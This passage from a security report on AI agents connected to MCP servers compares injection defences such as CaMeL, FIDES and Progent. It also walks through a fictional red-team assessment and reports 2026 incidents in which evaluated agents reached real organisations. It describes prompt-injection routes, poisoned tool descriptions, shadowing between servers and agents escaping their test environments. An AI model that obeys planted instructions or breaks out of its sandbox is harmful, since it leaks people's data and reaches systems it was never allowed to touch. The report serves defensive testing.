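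CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test based on a security team's work, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often a company would need it. CaMeLoT also can't replace the checks at run time. Of the 28 CaMeL policies the researchers tried to reproduce, they could fully check 22 in advance. Others depended on facts such as who has access to a shared file at run time.

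### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Sometimes outside text has to determine what the agent does next. An employee may ask the assistant to handle every request in a shared document or pay the bill in an attached file. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data. About 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks did, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. FIDES blocked many of the banking tasks, as intended, because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

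FIDES can allow some of these tasks by passing the planner very little information. For example, the isolated model might answer only yes or no when asked whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner then decides whether to create a calendar entry, and the isolated model extracts the date and participants without showing them to the planner. The yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an attacker's instruction. The researchers left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its benefit there is unknown.

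Even a one-bit answer can do damage if the question is important enough. If the assistant pays a bill whenever the isolated model answers "yes" to "Is this invoice genuine?", an attacker only has to make it answer "yes". The developer therefore has to choose questions where a wrong answer would do little harm.

*Twin Agent* (2026) uses one agent to explore untrusted material and send limited hints to a second agent, which performs the privileged actions. Hints can carry more information than a yes or no, but they also give an attacker more room to influence the second agent. Progent instead asks for approval when a document calls for a tool that the original request didn't mention, which works best if approval is rarely needed.

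### False content in a permitted message

An attacker may be able to do harm without a forbidden tool call. For example, a stranger could open an issue that makes the quarantined model write in its summary that customers reported no problems this week. Every policy would allow the assistant to send that summary to the support team, which might overlook a serious fault if it relied on the summary.

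Costa and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an email that causes the isolated model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require every argument of `send_email` to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant could never summarise customers' issues. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address attacks on an agent's text or attacks that make an agent prefer one permitted option, such as the attacker's product, over others. They recommend combining Progent with other defences, including models trained to resist injections.

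The reported attack rates largely leave this problem out. Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, but they excluded attacks that only changed some text. A simple precaution for the office assistant is to have conventional code add the number of issues and a link to each one below the summary. An employee would notice an empty summary above a list of 14 issues, but she could miss a subtler distortion.

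### Servers that are themselves malicious

CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted. If a malicious server's tool description includes an instruction to copy every email to a certain address, the planning model may add that step to its plan as though the developer had asked for it, and the interpreter would then treat the address as trusted. Progent's rules could block the address, but the model that writes the rules also reads information about the tools, so a malicious description could affect the rules too. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

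A server can also misuse data after a valid call, as `postmark-mcp` did. None of the four approaches checks what a server does with the arguments it receives. Restricting the server's outbound connections might not have helped either, because the stolen copies could go through the same email service as the original emails. Pinning the package to an earlier clean version would have kept the harmful code out.

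The company can't pin a remote server's code, but it can limit what the server receives by treating the server's operator as a reader of everything sent to it. In CaMeL or FIDES, a policy could then block the agent from sending a contract to an outside currency converter, even if the tool's description contained an instruction to send one. But an email server has to receive the messages it sends, so the company must still decide whether to trust the operator with them.

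## How does an assessment run from scoping to retesting?

A company that has limited what its assistant can reach must still check that the limits work. In an *assessment*, testers agree on what they may attack, run a chosen set of tests, rank their findings and later check the repairs. The office assistant's assessment below is fictional, including its findings and figures.

### Permission and scope

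The software company can give permission to test its own laptops, accounts and settings. Other companies run the issue tracker and the email service, so the testers need their consent too. The tracker's supplier agrees and provides a copy for testing. The email supplier refuses, so the testers will use a simulated mailbox.

A server's presence on the public internet doesn't mean its owner has agreed to a test. Padilla tested strangers' servers for research and justified this partly by the fact that anyone could reach them without a login. A tester working for a company shouldn't rely on that argument, because the owner may have forgotten to require a login.

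The written scope should answer five questions:

- Which systems, accounts and versions may the testers attack?
- Which tests does the company rule out, such as overloading a service?
- When will the tests run, and who can stop them?
- What must the testers do if they come across real customer data or a way into another company's system?
- What counts as a failure?

Before it sees any results, the company should decide what attack success rate it will accept. Otherwise it may accept 5% just because the tests produced that rate.

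### A map of data and authority

The inventory entry already lists the assistant's tools, credentials and data. The testers use it to map the ways somebody could get the assistant to do things that person isn't authorized to do, and choose a test for each.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Authority at risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to file store to email | The text of an issue | The employee's access to contracts and her email account | Whole-agent test with planted issues |
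| Issue to public comment | The text of an issue | Her access to contracts and her tracker account | The same test, with comments as the way out |
| Contractor's account to tracker server | Tool calls | The server's access to every project | Live test from each account |
| File request to file-store package | A file path | Everything her account can open on the laptop | Static scan, then live test |
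| Tool description to any tool | The description, if a server's operator turns hostile | The tools of all three servers | Whole-agent test with an altered description |

The map also shows that the host requires approval for each email and comment but not for reading, so the assistant can search the contracts without the employee noticing. The testers therefore need to record what the assistant reads as well as what it sends.

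### Checking the map against published guidance

The testers can compare their map with published lists of risks to see what they have missed. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes two that apply here. Its MCP Top 10, which it still describes as a beta, covers risks such as exposed tokens, tool poisoning and unapproved servers. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The categories in that list include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and exploitation of people's trust in an agent, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

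In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, released in May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends separating tools by the sensitivity of their data, running them in sandboxes, filtering outgoing connections and scanning the company's network for unapproved servers.

NIST's work on agents is less complete. On 27 October, it published ten design principles for agent identity, which grew out of the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and only minimal, temporary access that the company can revoke. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully support all ten principles.

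NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses, but the only outline available covers predictive AI. In January, NIST's centre for AI standards, then called CAISI, asked for comments on agent security through the Federal Register (2026).

A sixth document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), concerns the safety of the test itself. NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, because a September executive order directed US agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

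| Document | Status | Use in this assessment |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's MCP guidance | Version 1.0, advisory | Checks on servers, logs and outgoing traffic |
| OWASP MCP Top 10 | Beta | A list to compare with the map |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Released | Risks in the whole agent, such as poisoned memory |
| NIST's identity principles | Published, but the practice guide is still to come | Questions about accounts and permissions |
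| NIST's control overlays | In development | Nothing specific to agents yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | Published, voluntary | Containment of the test |

Published guidance broadly supports narrow permissions and good records. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, OWASP lists poor logging as a separate risk, and NIST wants a record that the agent can't alter. The testers' map had no check for logging, so they add one. After a successful attack, a colleague who sees only the logs must be able to work out what the assistant read, what it sent and on whose behalf.

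The organisations differ more on prompt injection. OWASP treats it as a central risk. The NSA recommends filtering tool output, partly by searching for forbidden keywords, along with sandboxes and other limits. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which is consistent with how poorly filters perform against adaptive attacks. In their joint document, the three agencies define a *control incident* as one where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. An assistant that uses an administrator's password it happened to find may therefore have caused a control incident, but one that follows instructions an attacker planted in an issue has not. A company that copied this definition into its own rules could leave out prompt injection, the attack it most needs to test.

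Some of the NSA's advice also needs adapting. The agency prefers local servers for private data because less information leaves the company. But a local server can often access everything the employee can, so this only works well with a sandbox. The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages, but this requires changes to both client and server, and the office can't change its suppliers' products. The guidance predates the July revision of MCP, so its warnings about stolen sessions apply mainly to older servers.

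### Two lists with the same labels

A tester who reports a finding as "MCP01" has to say which list the label comes from. Padilla's study with the scanner Corvus uses the labels MCP01 to MCP10 for its own categories, which have no connection with OWASP.

| Label | OWASP | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| MCP01 | Mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets | Tool poisoning |
| MCP02 | Permissions that grow over time | Insufficient access control |
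| MCP03 | Tool poisoning | Prompt injection through tool output |
| MCP04 | Supply-chain attacks | Manipulated resource addresses and SSRF |
| MCP05 | Command injection | Schema bypass |
| MCP06 | Prompt injection | Command injection |
| MCP07 | Insufficient authentication and authorization | Exposure of sensitive data |
| MCP08 | Lack of logs and monitoring | Weak authentication |
| MCP09 | Unapproved servers | Denial of service |
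| MCP10 | Context injection and over-sharing | Supply chain |

Padilla, for example, put 380 servers with weak or missing authentication under MCP08, but in OWASP's list that label means poor logging.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations had been misconfigured and dated back to April. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably attacked the code-hosting company Hugging Face in July.

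In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October. In some, test machines still had access to the live internet. The count is best treated as approximate because Parnes co-founded a security company and was writing an opinion article.

The office assistant is a much less capable attacker than a model in a cybersecurity evaluation. But the testers will deliberately try to make it send confidential files to strangers, and if they connect it to a real mailbox, a successful attack will do exactly that. They therefore set four requirements, which largely follow the agencies' October advice:

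- They simulate the services and fill them with invented data. The "outside" address belongs to a mail server on the test network that stores messages without delivering them.
- They create disposable credentials that work only in the test. The host runs on a fresh machine, which they erase afterwards, because an employee's laptop may hold saved passwords for real systems.
- They block outbound access, except to the model's provider through a monitored gateway. Before the first run, they try to open an outside web page from the test machine and confirm that it fails.
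- They agree on a stop procedure. A named person can shut down the machine and revoke every test account, and the test also stops if the monitoring fails.

The agencies also recommend telling an agent the limits of its task. This makes a violation easier to interpret, but the network still has to enforce the limits because the model may not follow the instruction.

Testing software can also have vulnerabilities. MCP Inspector, which developers use to test their servers, had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the tester's machine. The NSA notes that version 0.14.1 fixed it. Testers should therefore run testing software inside the same isolated environment.

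If the agent gets out, the testers should do more than close the gap before they continue. The October practices call for checking the monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism before agents restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that an organisation should resume only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk.

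Parnes objects that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies do advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. But this advice is voluntary, so an organisation that an agent has reached can't count on being told.

### Three findings

The testers run the planned tests and report three problems, with the most urgent at the top.

| Finding | Evidence | Consequence | Fix | Retest condition |
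|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted issue can extract a contract | In 12 of 100 runs, the canary contract reached the outside test address after a tester approved the email without reading it | A stranger could obtain a customer's contract | Give the summary task credentials that don't work for the file store | The file store refuses them, no contract leaks in new attacks, and the summaries are still correct |
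| The file-store package opens files outside its folder | A scan found an unchecked path, and a live call returned a marked file from another folder | An injection could reach saved keys | Run the package in a sandbox now, and install a corrected version when one exists | The original path and several variations fail, and permitted files still open |
| A contractor can delete issues | A call to `delete_issue` succeeded with the contractor's token, although his tool list didn't include it | The contractor, or someone who stole his token, could erase complaints | The tracker's supplier checks permissions on every call | The contractor's call fails, an administrator's works, and the testers have tried every other tool from both accounts |

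The contract leak comes first because anyone can open an issue, an attacker can try many times, and the company can't take back a contract once it has leaked. An attacker could use the file-store flaw to reach more than contracts, but only after a successful injection. Few people have contractor accounts, and the supplier can restore deleted issues from a backup.

A standard severity score wouldn't have produced this order by itself, because it rates the flaw in the package but doesn't account for the other servers connected to the host. Scores also vary between assessors, as they did for EchoLeak.

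### Fixes that are easy to verify

The company could have tried to stop the contract leak by instructing the assistant to ignore requests in issues. The testers would then have needed to run hundreds of attacks without a leak before trusting the fix, and those would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried. With separate credentials, one refused request shows that the summary task can't open the file store. The testers still have to check that the assistant can't find other credentials on the laptop, and run enough ordinary tasks to confirm that the summaries haven't got worse.

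A retest should also include attacks that differ from the original. Padilla describes a server called `frootai` that inserted a caller's text into its model's standing instructions. The patch neutralises characters that could make the text look like a new section of those instructions, but the model still reads the caller's words. The server could therefore pass a retest that repeated only the original attack, even if a differently worded instruction still worked.

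Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, nine were gone three days later. A server's disappearance does not prove that anyone has fixed it, since the same code can return at another address.

### Reporting a flaw in someone else's code

The company can put the file-store package in a sandbox, but only its maintainer can fix it for everyone else. The testers therefore send the maintainer a private report with the affected version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, its likely consequences and a suggested correction. They also say when they intend to publish. Padilla gave maintainers 90 days, a common period.

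Padilla reported most of the study's 68 vulnerabilities through GitHub's private reporting channel. Many of the servers' developers were individuals with no security contact or process for handling reports. Some fixed the problem within 24 hours, while others didn't reply for weeks. A few had abandoned their code, although copies were still running in public.

When private reporting wasn't available, Padilla opened an issue in the project's public repository. A public issue can also alert attackers, so it is safer to ask for a private contact without describing the vulnerability. If nobody replies, the testers can turn to the CERT Coordination Center, as Akamai did over Alibaba's server. For a malicious package, they should also contact the registry that distributes it.

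If the deadline passes without a fix, publication lets other users protect themselves but also gives attackers information. In the Cline case, Khan's publication prompted the company to remove its vulnerable agent, but an attack followed eight days later. A report can reduce this risk by explaining how to tell whether a system is affected and what to switch off, without including a working attack.

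Meanwhile, the company shouldn't wait for the maintainer. It can keep the package in its sandbox, correct its own copy or replace it. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers are no longer actively maintained and recommends using supported projects where possible. If the company corrects its own copy, it also becomes responsible for checking that copy for later flaws.

### Changes that call for a retest

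An assessment applies to the versions and settings the testers used. Any of the following changes should trigger a new test, though usually not a complete one.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the September release | All whole-agent tests, including ordinary tasks |
| Tool or server | The company adds a currency converter | The map, a scan and live test of the new server, and whole-agent tests of every new route |
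| Permission | The assistant can send email without approval | Tests of every route that uses the permission |
| Server version | The file store moves from 1.8.3 to 1.8.4 | The scan, the live tests and the comparison of tool descriptions |
| Endpoint | The tracker moves to another address | Checks of who owns the address, then logins and permissions |

Testing only a new tool's own server is not enough because of the risk of shadowing, in which one server affects how an agent uses another. In a demonstration by Invariant Labs that the NSA cites, a malicious server made an agent expose a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after the second use.

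The company can only respond to changes it notices. The NSA points out that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without triggering a review. Pinning will reveal some of these changes. For remote servers, the company can also ask suppliers to announce updates and, between assessments, repeat a few calls with known answers to see whether the responses have changed.
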